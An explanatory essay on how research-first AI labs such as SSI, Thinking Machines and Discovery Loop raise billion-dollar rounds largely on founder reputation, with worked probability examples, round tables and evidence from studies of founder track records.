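# Founder reputation as a substitute for evidence in frontier AI funding decisions

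## AI labs without products and the evidence investors do not have

A neolab is a young AI company that puts research first and raises large sums before it has a product. Its founders are usually researchers who left a leading lab such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Since 2024 investors have put tens of billions of dollars into neolabs, often with little evidence beyond who the founders were. How reasonable that was depends a good deal on what other evidence a new lab could have shown them.

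The word "neolab" comes from investors and the technology press, who use it loosely. Palazzolo's *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI* applies it to research-focused AI labs in general. Kate Clark of the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Low reposted in *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors* (2026), uses it for startups that put long-term research and new models ahead of immediate profit. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, includes the founders' background in its definition, saying they typically come from leading industrial or academic AI groups.

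Radical Ventures describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the "existence proofs" that investors cite when they back a newcomer. OpenAI began in 2015 as a small research group and later committed itself fully to the then unproven idea that bigger neural networks would be more capable. Seven people left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021. Both companies now have revenue in the tens of billions of dollars a year. Together they raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT appeared; according to the firm, neolabs have raised about seven times that in a single year. It dates the surge in funding to June 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product was a safe AI more capable than humans.

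### What a venture investor buys

A venture investor buys shares in a private company, usually a minority of them, and profits only if those shares later sell for more, whether through a sale of the company, a stock market listing or a resale to another investor. Most companies in a venture fund return little or nothing, so a few winners have to cover the losses on the rest. Radical Ventures expects that most neolabs will not reach the frontier, but that one that does could justify a whole portfolio. An investor can therefore have good reason to back a lab that will probably fail, but the decision depends on how small the lab's chance of success is, which is hard to estimate without evidence.

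A startup's first main sale of shares to professional investors is the seed round, and the second is the Series A. Each sale implies a valuation, a price for the whole company, which people quote either before the new cash arrives (pre-money) or after (post-money). Ineffable Intelligence, a London lab whose founder, David Silver, led celebrated projects at DeepMind, raised a seed round of about $1.1 billion. The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence* gives a pre-money valuation of about $4 billion and a later figure of $5.1 billion, which is probably post-money because it equals the first figure plus the cash raised. At that valuation, $1.1 billion buys about 22% of the company. Nobody appraised the other 78%, since the valuation is just the price of each new share multiplied by the total number of shares.

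Investors can also pay in tranches, with each part due on a set date or when the company achieves an agreed result. Tranches tied to results act as a check on the company, but not all tranches do. 虎嗅网's *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？* (2026), the Chinese version of a Forbes article, reports that Ineffable raised its seed round in two parts, first $11 million at a pre-money valuation of about $55 million, then $1.1 billion at $4 billion roughly a month later. The share price rose more than seventyfold between the two. The public heard only the second valuation, which was higher than the average across the round.

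Before investing, an investor carries out due diligence to check whether the company is what its founders say it is. For a business with sales, the investor reads the accounts and contracts, calls customers, confirms who owns the technology, and asks former colleagues about the founders. Much of this is impossible for a lab with no customers. IT Juzi, a Chinese startup database, looked at nine AI companies worldwide that had passed a $1 billion valuation within six months of their founding in 2026. 虎嗅网's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026) describes due diligence on them as no more than leafing through the founder's CV.

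That is a journalist's interpretation, and probably too strong, since investors rarely let outsiders see their files. Clark found that some investors were asking harder questions after several founders left Thinking Machines, a neolab started by a former OpenAI executive. Dave Munichiello of the venture firm GV told her he wants to know whether founders mean to stay for a decade or are after money because they have "four houses" to pay for. These are real checks on the founders, but they don't test the lab's method.

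### Commercial, capability and safety evidence

A new lab almost by definition lacks commercial evidence, meaning customers, revenue and growth, and it may lack it for years. Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) write in *The Neolab Wild West*, for the venture firm NEA, that investors in these labs must be comfortable waiting five to seven years for a commercial signal. There are exceptions, such as the robot-hand maker AGILINK, one of the nine companies in IT Juzi's list, which had delivered 8,000 hands and turned a profit within half a year. But where a lab's business is long-term research, asking for sales at the seed round amounts to refusing to fund it, so investors cannot be faulted for deciding without them.

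Capability evidence is a different matter. It consists of results showing that a lab's method or model can do what the lab says it can. A result at the scale of the largest models cannot exist at founding, because producing it takes the computers that the round is supposed to pay for. Smaller results can exist. A founder who claims a more efficient way to train models could:

- train a small model with the new method and another with the standard one, on the same data and with the same amount of computing;
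- repeat this at three or four sizes, to see whether the advantage grows or shrinks;
- give an outside researcher the code to rerun it;
- write down beforehand which result would count as failure.

This evidence would not be conclusive, since an advantage in small models can disappear in large ones, but an investor would still learn more from it than from a conversation.

Some investors may be getting such results in private. Leonis Capital, a venture firm, reports that labs selectively show investors their internal test results. 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese translation of the Leonis report, adds that technical milestones exist but differ from lab to lab, mostly stay secret and seldom allow comparison. A funding round that appears to lack evidence may therefore have had some. Outsiders cannot tell, and in most cases neither can an investor who sees only the results one lab chose to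 show and has nothing to compare them with.

How much a founder claims also matters. In a podcast remark that Clark quotes, Sutskever described his plans as looking into a few ideas that seem promising to him. That is honest, and no experiment could contradict it. An investor who pays on those terms is funding a person's freedom to explore, and there is little for capability evidence to support or refute until the founder names a method.

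A safety claim is a lab's statement that its systems, methods or organisation will avoid serious harm. Safety evidence is whatever would let someone else judge that claim, such as test results, documents or outside reviews. At founding, a lab has no model to test, but it can already write down who has the authority to stop a training run, which findings would oblige them to stop it, and how it will protect its models from theft. It can also agree to third-party evaluation, meaning testing or review by a body it does not control, and say whether that body may publish what it finds. Such documents do not prove that people will follow them, but they give investors, regulators and employees specific commitments to hold the lab to. Producing them takes some weeks of work, and the lab gives up some freedom.

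The three gaps have different causes. Revenue is missing because the labs have not had time to earn it. Much of the capability evidence is missing because it is expensive to produce, though expense does not explain the absence of small experiments. Neither time nor expense explains the lack of a stopping rule. One kind of evidence also cannot replace another, so a striking capability result does not strengthen a lab's safety claim, and if anything makes it more important that the claim is true.

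### How many labs and how much money

No official register of neolabs exists, and published counts differ by a factor of more than two. Leonis Capital counts 119 labs that have raised $94.3 billion since 2024. Radical Ventures' 2026 report counts more than 40 labs and $40 billion, and Kotite and Rosenberg, in *Radical Reads*, also give 2024 as the starting year. Clark wrote in January 2026 that researchers and investors generally put the number "in the dozens".

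Most of the gap comes from which companies each firm counts. The Leonis list includes companies working on humanoid robots, drug and materials discovery, and defence systems, as well as Chinese labs and Mistral, a French developer with a substantial business. Radical Ventures excludes frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and assigns only $15 billion to neolabs pursuing general intelligence. Average funding per lab is similar, at about $800 million on the Leonis figures and roughly $1 billion on Radical's, so the firms disagree mainly about how many companies belong. The cut-off date also matters. Radical says financing has been doubling every two quarters, and at that rate a count goes out of date within months.

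NEA's figures look far larger because they add up the labs' valuations rather than the money they raised. Joshi and colleagues value 86 AI research labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, at about $1.68 trillion in total. General-purpose frontier labs account for about 93.6% of that, which leaves about $108 billion for the other labs.

Leonis found that only 16 of its 119 labs had disclosed any revenue. Some of the other 103 may also have revenue, since a private company can earn money without disclosing it, but the report describes most of the labs as still pre-commercial. Even among the 16, revenue explains little of the valuation. Mistral reported about $400 million in annual recurring revenue and the robotics company Skild $30 million, and both were valued at $14 billion.

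Every firm behind these counts invests in AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Raises New Fund to Back AI Startups* (2025) describes Leonis as a San Francisco firm with a new $25 million fund for AI startups. Jenny Xiao, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the firm's two heads. Radical Ventures lists its holdings at the end of its report and invites neolab founders to write in. Radical led a $1.2 billion seed round in December 2026 for Discovery Loop, a company led by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, according to a Financial Times story summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. NEA has backed World Labs, Sakana AI and CuspAI, and its article also ends with an appeal to founders.

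A firm in that position gains if the field looks large and established, so its choice of what to include deserves some suspicion. The totals deserve less suspicion because they rest mainly on rounds that companies and reporters have already made public. Leonis is also unflattering about the market it invests in, comparing the pricing of neolabs to an auction of researchers.

### When reputation is evidence and when it is a substitute

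Founder reputation is what investors believe about a founder based on past work, past employers and the opinion of peers. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models before starting his own company in 2026, can point to more than a billion downloads. Anyone can check that figure, although it describes work he did with Alibaba's staff and computers. Peer opinion is weaker evidence, and it can be circular. Leonis observes that investors treat how fast a lab's valuation rises as a sign of quality, although that speed reflects investors' own enthusiasm. A good opinion of a founder that is based on the last funding round is therefore not further evidence for investing in the next one.

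Reputation is *evidence* for a claim when learning about it changes a well-founded estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. An estimate is well-founded when it rests on something other than the impression the reputation makes, such as how often founders with similar records have succeeded.

Reputation is a *substitute* for evidence when an investor accepts it in place of evidence the lab could have produced before the investment. The term applies only if that evidence would have cost little compared with the investment and might have changed its amount, price or terms.

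Reputation can meet both definitions at once because they concern separate questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a well-known researcher wants $500 million to develop a training method that needs a tenth of the usual data. In records the investor's firm has kept for years, 5% of such methods worked at full scale among founders in general, compared with 20% among founders with a comparable history. The researcher's reputation is good evidence because it raises the estimated chance of success from 5% to 20%.

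In this example, the investor could also ask for a small experiment that would take a month and cost $300,000. A method that will work at full scale passes the experiment 90% of the time, and one that will not still passes 30% of the time. If the method starts with a 20% chance of working, the chance of a pass is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42%. After a pass, the chance that the method works is 0.18/0.42, about 43%. After a failure, it is 0.02/0.58, a little over 3%. If the deal makes sense only when that chance is above 10%, a failed experiment would end it, and failure is more likely than a pass. An investor who invests without asking for the experiment has used reputation as a substitute for evidence, even though the reputation was informative. Investing without revenue figures is not a substitution of this kind, because the figures did not exist.

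The researcher also promises to stop training if the model shows dangerous abilities. The firm's records cover whether methods worked but not whether founders kept promises like this, so the 20% does not apply here. If a founder had once halted a lucrative project over a safety finding, that would be evidence. Producing a written stopping rule that names the person responsible for it would take perhaps two weeks. If the investor doesn't ask for one because the researcher is eminent, they are relying on reputation, which is not evidence on this question, in place of evidence they could have obtained.

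The lab could have run the experiment before seeking money and shown every investor the result. Once a crowded round had begun, a single investor may well have been unable to wait for the experiment, because a rival would have funded the lab while it ran. That competition explains why investors accept the founder's reputation instead, but it leaves them knowing no more than before about whether the method works.

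## How a lab with nothing to sell raises a billion dollars

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines Lab, Flapping Airplanes, AMI Labs, Mirendil and Discovery Loop have each raised more than $1 billion since 2024 with little or nothing to sell. Their rounds went much the same way. A researcher, usually from a large lab, pitched a technical idea or just a goal, and a lead investor agreed on a price. Others joined at that price, while the founders negotiated control of the company and a supply of computers. Some labs were raising again within months at several times the earlier price.

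### The founder and the pitch

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded SSI a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. For a long time the company's website held little more than a mission statement and a jobs link, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. SSI publicly named its goal, safe superintelligence, but no method for reaching it, though investors may have heard more in private.

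Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, seems to have told investors even less about Thinking Machines. Future Nexus' *AI's Pre-Product Gold Rush* (2025) cites reports that she did not tell prospective investors what the company was working on, and that her pitch deck contained no product or financial plan. She could show them a team, however, and McKay's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines* names John Schulman and Bob McGrew, both well known from OpenAI, among the people she had attracted. Robin Wigglesworth of the Financial Times called such ventures "pre-plan companies".

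Radical Ventures describes a "breakaway pattern" in which a research team leaves a leading lab to pursue a specific thesis. Most of the other founders fit it:

- Jeff Dean, who joined Google in 1999 and became its chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop with three Google colleagues, as Reuters' *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean’s AI startup* (2026) recounts.
- Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, started AMI Labs in Paris to build AI that copes better with the physical world.
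- Mirendil's chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, co-led a team at Google DeepMind, and its technology chief built the first version of Anthropic's internal AI research platform, according to Rojas (2026), in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*.

Flapping Airplanes is a partial exception. Its co-founder Ben Spector was a Stanford PhD student when he approached investors in autumn 2025. According to an article reposted on The Lowdown Blog (2026), he had no slide deck, no near-term plan to make money and no idea for a hit product, only a new approach to training models and a wish to hire talented young researchers. Venture firms competed to back him anyway, so a long record at a famous lab is not strictly necessary.

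His company's thesis is also the easiest of the six to test. Flapping Airplanes wants to train models with less data and computing power and to get more work out of each chip. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes its "megakernel", a single program that runs several workloads on a graphics chip at once so that the chip does not sit idle. Anyone with the code and one chip could time that program against standard software. An investor could have asked for the result, and some may have. The figure that was made public is hypothetical. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that co-founder Asher Spector said getting 10% more performance from every chip would be enormously valuable, but he had not claimed to have achieved it.

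### The lead investor and the price

A lead investor negotiates the share price and main terms with the founders, and usually supplies a large part of the money. Greenoaks, a San Francisco venture firm, planned to put $500 million into SSI's second round (Nolan, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*, 2025). Andreessen Horowitz led the Thinking Machines seed round at a $10 billion valuation before the new cash (Bloomberg, *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation*, 2025). Later articles give $12 billion because they include that cash. AMI Labs was less than three months old when investors agreed to a $3.5 billion valuation (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026).

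In the table below, the share sold is the new cash divided by the company's value after the round. A range means reports don't make clear whether the valuation includes the new cash.

| Lab and date | Raised | Valuation | Share sold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI, September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | 17–20% | Nolan |
| SSI, 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | about 6% | 机器之心 |
| Thinking Machines, June 2025 | about $2 billion | $10 billion pre-money | 17% | Bloomberg |
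| Flapping Airplanes, January 2026 | $180 million | $1.5 billion | 11–12% | Rojas |
| AMI Labs, March 2026 | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion pre-money | 23% | Bloomberg |
| Mirendil, June 2026 | $200 million | about $1 billion | 17–20% | Rojas |
| Flapping Airplanes, October 2026 | $1 billion | $6 billion | 14–17% | Stanciuc |

In all of these rounds except SSI's second, the new investors received between about a tenth and a quarter of the company. Founders rarely want to sell more than that because they expect to sell shares again later. So a lab that plans to spend $1 billion and will sell 15% to 20% of its shares has to ask for a valuation of roughly $5 billion to $6.7 billion, however promising its method is. The valuation probably depends as much on the cost of computers and the founders' bargaining position as on anyone's estimate of what the research is worth. Lead investors use their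 judgement of the research mainly to decide whether to invest.

SSI's second round doesn't fit this account. The company didn't need a $32 billion valuation to raise $2 billion, yet investors accepted about 6% of the shares where others had received three times as much. The most likely reason is that investors were competing for a small number of shares.

Discovery Loop's seed round gives some idea of the technical evidence that a three-month-old lab can offer. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced on December 2 that the company had raised $1.2 billion, led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures. The company did not disclose a valuation, and Dean gave few details of what it intends to sell, as *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) points out. He reported that AI agents had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" on the company's models and infrastructure,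 but not how many of those loops improved anything. He also wrote that his staff are at least ten times as productive per person as teams they have seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics", but he named neither the metrics nor the teams. Readers could have checked this claim if he had published one task with the time his staff took and the time a comparable group took.

Dean has also begun sharing early results privately with a small group of companies. The lead investors may have seen those results, or better ones. But the post appeared after the round had closed, and an investor who committed in September would have had less evidence than the post's readers.

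### The investors who follow

Once a lead investor has agreed terms, other investors decide whether to join on those terms. They see the same founders and the same pitch, but they also know that the lead has said yes. In a popular round, they have little leverage to ask for more. Discovery Loop's round was oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than the company wanted. Thinking Machines reportedly set a minimum investment of $50 million.

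The value of a long list of investors as evidence depends on whether they checked the lab's method separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has a 20% chance of working, and that a technical review approves 70% of the methods that work and 30% of those that don't. One approval raises the chance to about 37%. Three approvals, each based on the investor's own review, raise it to about 76%. If the second and third investors trusted the first instead of running their own reviews, the chance is still about 37%.

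More than 200 individuals invested in Discovery Loop, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li. Several are as qualified as anyone to judge a new method, so their participation could be stronger evidence than another fund's. But Dean didn't say in his post how much each invested or whether any of them examined the work. A scientist may put a modest sum into a former colleague's company out of confidence in the colleague. In that case the investment reflects a peer's opinion of the founder, which the lead investor already had.

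### Control, instalments and computers

The founders and the lead investor also agree on who can overrule whom. Future Nexus reports that Murati's board vote at Thinking Machines equals all the other votes combined plus one. With four other directors, she would have five votes to their four, and investors could not outvote her by adding more directors. Investors may have separate contractual rights, such as a veto over selling the company, but those terms are private.

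Investors who have misjudged a founder can usually press the board to change the plan or the chief executive. Under Murati's terms, her investors cannot do so against her will, so checks before the investment matter more. Yet they reportedly accepted a pitch without a product or a financial plan.

A dispute over who should run the research soon followed. According to Contrary Research, part of a venture firm, three senior people told Murati they disliked the company's direction and asked her to give Barret Zoph the final say over technical decisions. She replied that Zoph's recent productivity had disappointed her. The three had already been talking to OpenAI and Meta about leaving together. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the company lost three of its six co-founders, including its chief technology officer. Even if investors had agreed with the dissenters, they could not have forced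 the change through the board. They also could not have stopped anyone from leaving, although the team was most of what they had paid for.

Negotiators also decide when the money arrives. The Financial Times's Lex column has pointed out that investors may pay headline sums in stages, so a lab that announces $1 billion may hold much less. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a sum is being paid in stages or whether later payments depend on results. Neither Dean's announcement nor the one SSI and Nvidia issued in July 2026 includes a payment schedule.

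Computing supply matters almost as much as cash, because a neolab will spend most of its cash on computing. This gives a role to strategic investors, which invest partly for other gains, such as selling chips or cloud services to the lab. Google invested in Mirendil's second round and also supplies it with cloud computing. Nvidia put about $5 billion into SSI, according to *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) in the Israeli newspaper Globes, which expects the money to return to Nvidia as chip purchases.

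A supplier that gets some of its investment back as sales can reasonably pay more for a lab's shares than an investor who gets only shares. The price it pays is therefore a poor guide to the lab's value to anyone else, and a later investor who treats that price as a neutral estimate will tend to overpay.

### What raises the price of the next round

A lab that returns for more money without public results can still point to good hires, more computers, test results shown privately to investors, or other investors eager to join. Some of these make the lab more likely to succeed, since good researchers do better work and a larger computer allows experiments that a smaller one does not. But they are still a weak sign that the founding idea is right.

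A lab's hires are partly a product of its earlier funding. Dean wrote that Discovery Loop raised its money to assemble an extraordinary team, and the team is also the main attraction for investors. Researchers may join because a lab is rich, investors may then value it more highly because those researchers joined, and the higher value helps it recruit again. This can continue without anyone learning whether the method works. A researcher who joined after seeing an experiment succeed would be better evidence than one who joined for the salary, but an investor cannot easily tell which is which from a list of new hires.

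One company's valuation can also make another's fundraising seem more plausible. In April 2025, when Murati was reportedly seeking $2 billion, Fortune (2025) argued that the sum was less implausible than it looked, and pointed to SSI's reported valuation of $30 billion. At the time, SSI had published no research and sold nothing. Its valuation showed that investors were willing to pay such sums, which helped in predicting whether Murati would get the money, but it was not evidence of what her company could do.

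Flapping Airplanes' valuation rose from $1.5 billion to $6 billion in nine months. Index Ventures and Lux Capital led the second round, and Index described the company as having "a couple dozen people", or roughly $250 million of valuation per person. Neither Stanciuc nor Rojas mentions an experimental result that would account for the rise. The size of the budget explains much of it. The company raised more than five times as much as in January, and selling 14% to 17% of the shares for $1 billion requires a valuation in this range. Investors still had to agree that the lab deserved a bigger budget, and their reasons are mostly private.

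Mirendil did publish a result in October 2026, when it announced that one researcher working with AI agents had trained a model from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of computing. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code. This is capability evidence for the company's main claim, that agents let very small teams do frontier research. The computing cost less than 1% of the $1 billion that Mirendil raised in November. A lab can apparently produce such evidence within months of its launch, although Mirendil needed part of its $200 million seed round to do so.

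In September, several weeks before Mirendil published anything, it was reportedly already negotiating to raise up to $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation. Investors may have seen the training run in progress and been persuaded by it, or they may have settled on a price first and welcomed the later confirmation. Mirendil did not disclose the final valuation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the published result changed it.

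Thinking Machines is the only case here in which investors resisted the price. In November 2025 the company sought up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. It had launched Tinker, a tool for customising other developers' open models, but had no model of its own. Co-founders left during the same months, and the round did not close.

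By September 2026 the company had far more to show. It had released its first model, Inkling, in July, a year after the seed round, though *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company admitted the model was not the best available. Its revenue was reportedly running above $100 million a year, but the valuation under discussion was lower, at $40 billion or a little more. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first reported a raise of at least $1 billion, with the existing investor Accel in talks to lead. According to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026), an updated version put the raise at $5 billion to $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half.

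So the asking price fell by about a fifth while the evidence improved. One possible reason is that investors in 2025 were valuing the founding team, and half of the co-founders had since left. Another is that a model can disappoint investors only once it exists. However, nobody paid either price, and market sentiment may have changed in between. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, an article by Стаценко on a Russian business site, reports that on November 6 the company was still preparing a $5 billion round at a $40 billion valuation, and that a third of its staff had left.

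Dina traces the September figures to Andreessen Horowitz, which had led the seed round and was updating the investors in its own funds. A lead investor knows a lot about the company, but it also benefits when people believe that the shares it holds have more than tripled in value. Once newspapers had printed the figures, any other investor negotiating with Thinking Machines would have known what price to expect.

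### Nvidia's inspection of SSI

SSI is the best test of whether private evidence can replace public evidence. Its valuation rose from $5 billion in September 2024 to $32 billion in 2025 without a published result. Gross, then its chief executive, left for Meta in mid-2025. On July 27, 2026, SSI and Nvidia announced a long-term partnership in which Nvidia invested in SSI and gave it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform. NVIDIA (2026) wrote that it entered the partnership after "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research". *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expected ten times as much computing power within a year and declared that its research was now "worth scaling".

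Nvidia employs many people who could judge such research, so this went beyond checking Sutskever's credentials. It is the clearest public sign that an investor in any of these labs examined the science before investing. If Nvidia's engineers ran SSI's code and compared it with standard methods, Nvidia had real evidence of capability.

The announcement doesn't identify who looked at the research, what they saw or whether they ran anything themselves, and it gives no result that other researchers could try to reproduce. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia credited SSI with significant research milestones. The press release doesn't say this, and refers only to a new research direction and to research that Sutskever considers worthy of scaling up.

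However much Nvidia learned from inspecting SSI, other investors therefore have to infer it from the fact that Nvidia invested. That is weak evidence, because Nvidia has invested in five of the six labs discussed here, all except Discovery Loop, and sells chips to the industry. It might well have backed SSI even after an unimpressive inspection.

Even the sum is uncertain. Neither company disclosed it, and published totals for SSI's funding differ:

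- The rounds of 2024 and 2025 add up to $3 billion.
- SiliconANGLE, in July, put the total at more than $7 billion.
- Globes, in August, gave $7 billion, including about $5 billion from Nvidia. That would leave only $2 billion for the earlier rounds.
- Rojas, in October, gave $8 billion, which is what the earlier rounds and a $5 billion investment by Nvidia would come to.

The last figure is the most consistent, but it depends on an unconfirmed estimate of Nvidia's share. The $32 billion valuation given with these totals dates from 2025, and the announcement does not include the price Nvidia paid.

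In August 2026 it seemed that the public would soon be able to judge SSI's work directly. Early that month Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides owns shares in SSI, said on a podcast that the lab planned to release its first model in August. Later in the month Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which also owns shares in SSI, wrote that he had just gained access to a new model and that it would be the year's most important release. He did not name the developer, but according to 机器之心, readers concluded from the hints that it was SSI. There were also rumours that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after training. Meanwhile, Globes reported that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress.

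Baker and Casado were in a position to know more than other people, but they had already invested, and their firms stood to gain if others expected a breakthrough. Their hints were the closest thing outside observers had to evidence of SSI's capabilities. SSI had released nothing by the end of August. In late October, Rojas wrote that SSI had published no research and launched no product since its founding in 2024. As of early December, it still seems to have done neither.

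## What a founder's record predicts

The investors in SSI, Thinking Machines and similar labs paid largely for what the founders had done before. Economists have measured how well a founder's record predicts an ordinary startup's success and found a modest effect. But most of their data cover people who had already built a company, which few neolab founders have done.

### Records as signals

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a credential can be informative even if earning it teaches nothing. An employer can see an applicant's degree but not their ability. If the degree takes able people less effort than it takes others, the wage offered to graduates can make it worth earning only for able people, which lets the employer tell the two groups apart. If everyone could earn the degree with equal ease, the employer would learn nothing from it.

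A weak researcher would struggle to lead the development of a widely used model, so having led one is a fairly strong signal of a founder's research ability. Having worked at OpenAI is a weaker signal because the company employs thousands of people. That signal is weaker still when an investor is choosing between neolabs, since most neolab founders come from a leading lab.

A founder's decision to leave a good job can also be a signal. Shai Bernstein, a finance professor at Stanford, said that people with many other options show confidence in an idea by choosing to pursue it (Zimmerman, 2015, *Shai Bernstein*). The strength of that signal depends on how much they give up. An engineer who left Google in 2013 for a startup trying to raise $1.3 million took a real risk. A researcher who can raise $1 billion within months gives up much less, so the choice is weaker evidence that they believe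 in the idea.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment an investor should make. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 5% chance means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. The rule is then:

odds after learning of the record = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of eventual successes who have the record, divided by the share of eventual failures who have it. Suppose 60% of founders who succeed had led a major project, and 20% of those who fail had. The ratio is 3, which raises an estimated 5% chance of success to about 14%. If 95% of the successes and 90% of the failures had worked at a leading lab, the ratio is only 1.06 and the estimate stays at about 5%. Spence's condition affects the share of failures who have the record, which is low when weak candidates find the record hard to acquire.

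### Founders who had succeeded before

Nobody has measured these ratios for neolabs. The best-known figures for venture-backed companies in general come from *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010). They followed 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies, most of whom started between 1986 and 2000. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. They adjusted for industry, year, location, the company's stage and its investors' experience.

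Founders whose previous company had succeeded had about a 30% chance of succeeding again, compared with 21% for first-time founders and 22% for founders who had failed before. People often quote 18% for first-time founders, a figure that Lerner (2010), a co-author, gave in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*. With 18%, an earlier success would nearly double the odds, raising a 5% chance to about 9%. With the published 21%, it would raise a 5% chance to about 8%.

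The table below shows the same calculation for several of the study's comparisons. The multiplier is one group's odds divided by the other's, and the last column shows the result of applying it to a company that would have a 5% chance with first-time founders.

| Comparison with first-time founders | Success rates | Odds multiplier | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder succeeded before | 30.3% against 20.9% | 1.6 | 8% |
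| Founder failed before | 21.8% against 20.9% | 1.1 | 5% |
| Company with at least one previously successful founder | 30.7% against 17.1% | 2.1 | 10% |
| The same, comparing companies backed by the same venture firm | 28.9% against 17.5% | 1.9 | 9% |

The company-level rows are probably the better guide to a neolab, which usually has several founders. All of these estimates rest on only about 260 people who had succeeded with a first company and then started another. Applying the estimates to a company that is unlikely to succeed also assumes that the multiplier stays the same when success is rare, which the data do not test because about a quarter of the founders in the sample succeeded.

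An investor who lets a founder's reputation raise an estimate from 5% to 20% is multiplying the odds by 4.75, more than twice the largest multiplier in the table. A researcher's record could justify that, but the investor would need a reason to think so. The investor could also reach such a figure by mistakenly counting the same achievement several times. A famous paper, a senior title and the praise of colleagues may all come from one project. If each seems to multiply the odds by 1.6, treating them as independent raises the estimate from 5% to 18%, but it should rise only to about 8% if they all reflect one achievement.

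Founders may succeed twice because they are skilled, or because other people expect them to. Gompers and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking at when founders entered a market. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who started their first company in a good industry and year tended to do so again, which looks like skill. Their second companies also did better than competitors. Gompers and colleagues attribute this to a good record attracting better staff, suppliers and customers, who make success more likely.

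A later experiment supports part of this explanation. In NBER's *Track Record of Startups' Investors Draws Potential Workers*, a job site randomly showed some users that a highly successful investor had backed a startup. Those users were 26% more likely to click for details of a job there and 67% more likely to submit an application. The experiment tested an investor's reputation, but a famous founder's plausibly has a similar effect. Reputation can therefore be evidence of success partly because it helps cause it. A founder's reputation should help a neolab more with hiring than with its central research question, since good researchers can discover that a training method does not work but cannot make it work.

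Even when a founder's record predicts success, investors can overpay for it. If the record means an 8% chance of success rather than 5%, the shares are worth about 1.6 times as much, provided that success would be worth the same in both cases. Gompers and colleagues found, to their surprise, that venture firms in the years they studied paid no premium for companies whose founders had succeeded before. Neolab investors do pay a premium, and some pay far more than 1.6 times what an unknown founder could ask. Paying that much requires a further justification, such as the hope of an exceptionally large win.

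### What investors respond to

Investors look first at people. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. According to a 2016 draft of the paper, 47% of firms named the management team as the most important factor in choosing an investment, and 37% named something about the business, such as the product or the market. Early-stage investors put more weight on the team than late-stage investors did. Healthcare investors were the only group without a clear preference for the team, perhaps because a drug or device can be tested separately from the people who invented it.

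The average firm spent 118 hours on due diligence for a deal and called 10 references, though early-stage firms did less of both. Almost half of the respondents said they often made gut decisions, and only about one in ten had analysed their own past investments quantitatively. An investor who has never counted how often founders with a given record succeeded has no well-founded success rate to start from when weighing a founder's reputation. Published research could supply one, but the published figures are smaller than neolab prices would suggest.

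In the survey, roughly half of the investors said they set a valuation from the amount they were investing and the share of the company they wanted. Early-stage investors were more likely to do so. Most neolab valuations seem to follow the same rule.

Investors may not act as they report, and successful firms were probably overrepresented, since the response rate was as high as 37% among alumni of one elite business school and only 4% on the largest mailing list. An experiment avoids the first problem. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2014), in *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, worked with AngelList, a website where startups look for money from angel investors (individuals who invest their own funds). In the summer of 2013 they sent 16,981 emails about 21 real startups to 4,494 investors. Each email described the business, but the researchers randomly hid information about the team, existing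 investors, or "traction", meaning early signs of demand such as revenue or users.

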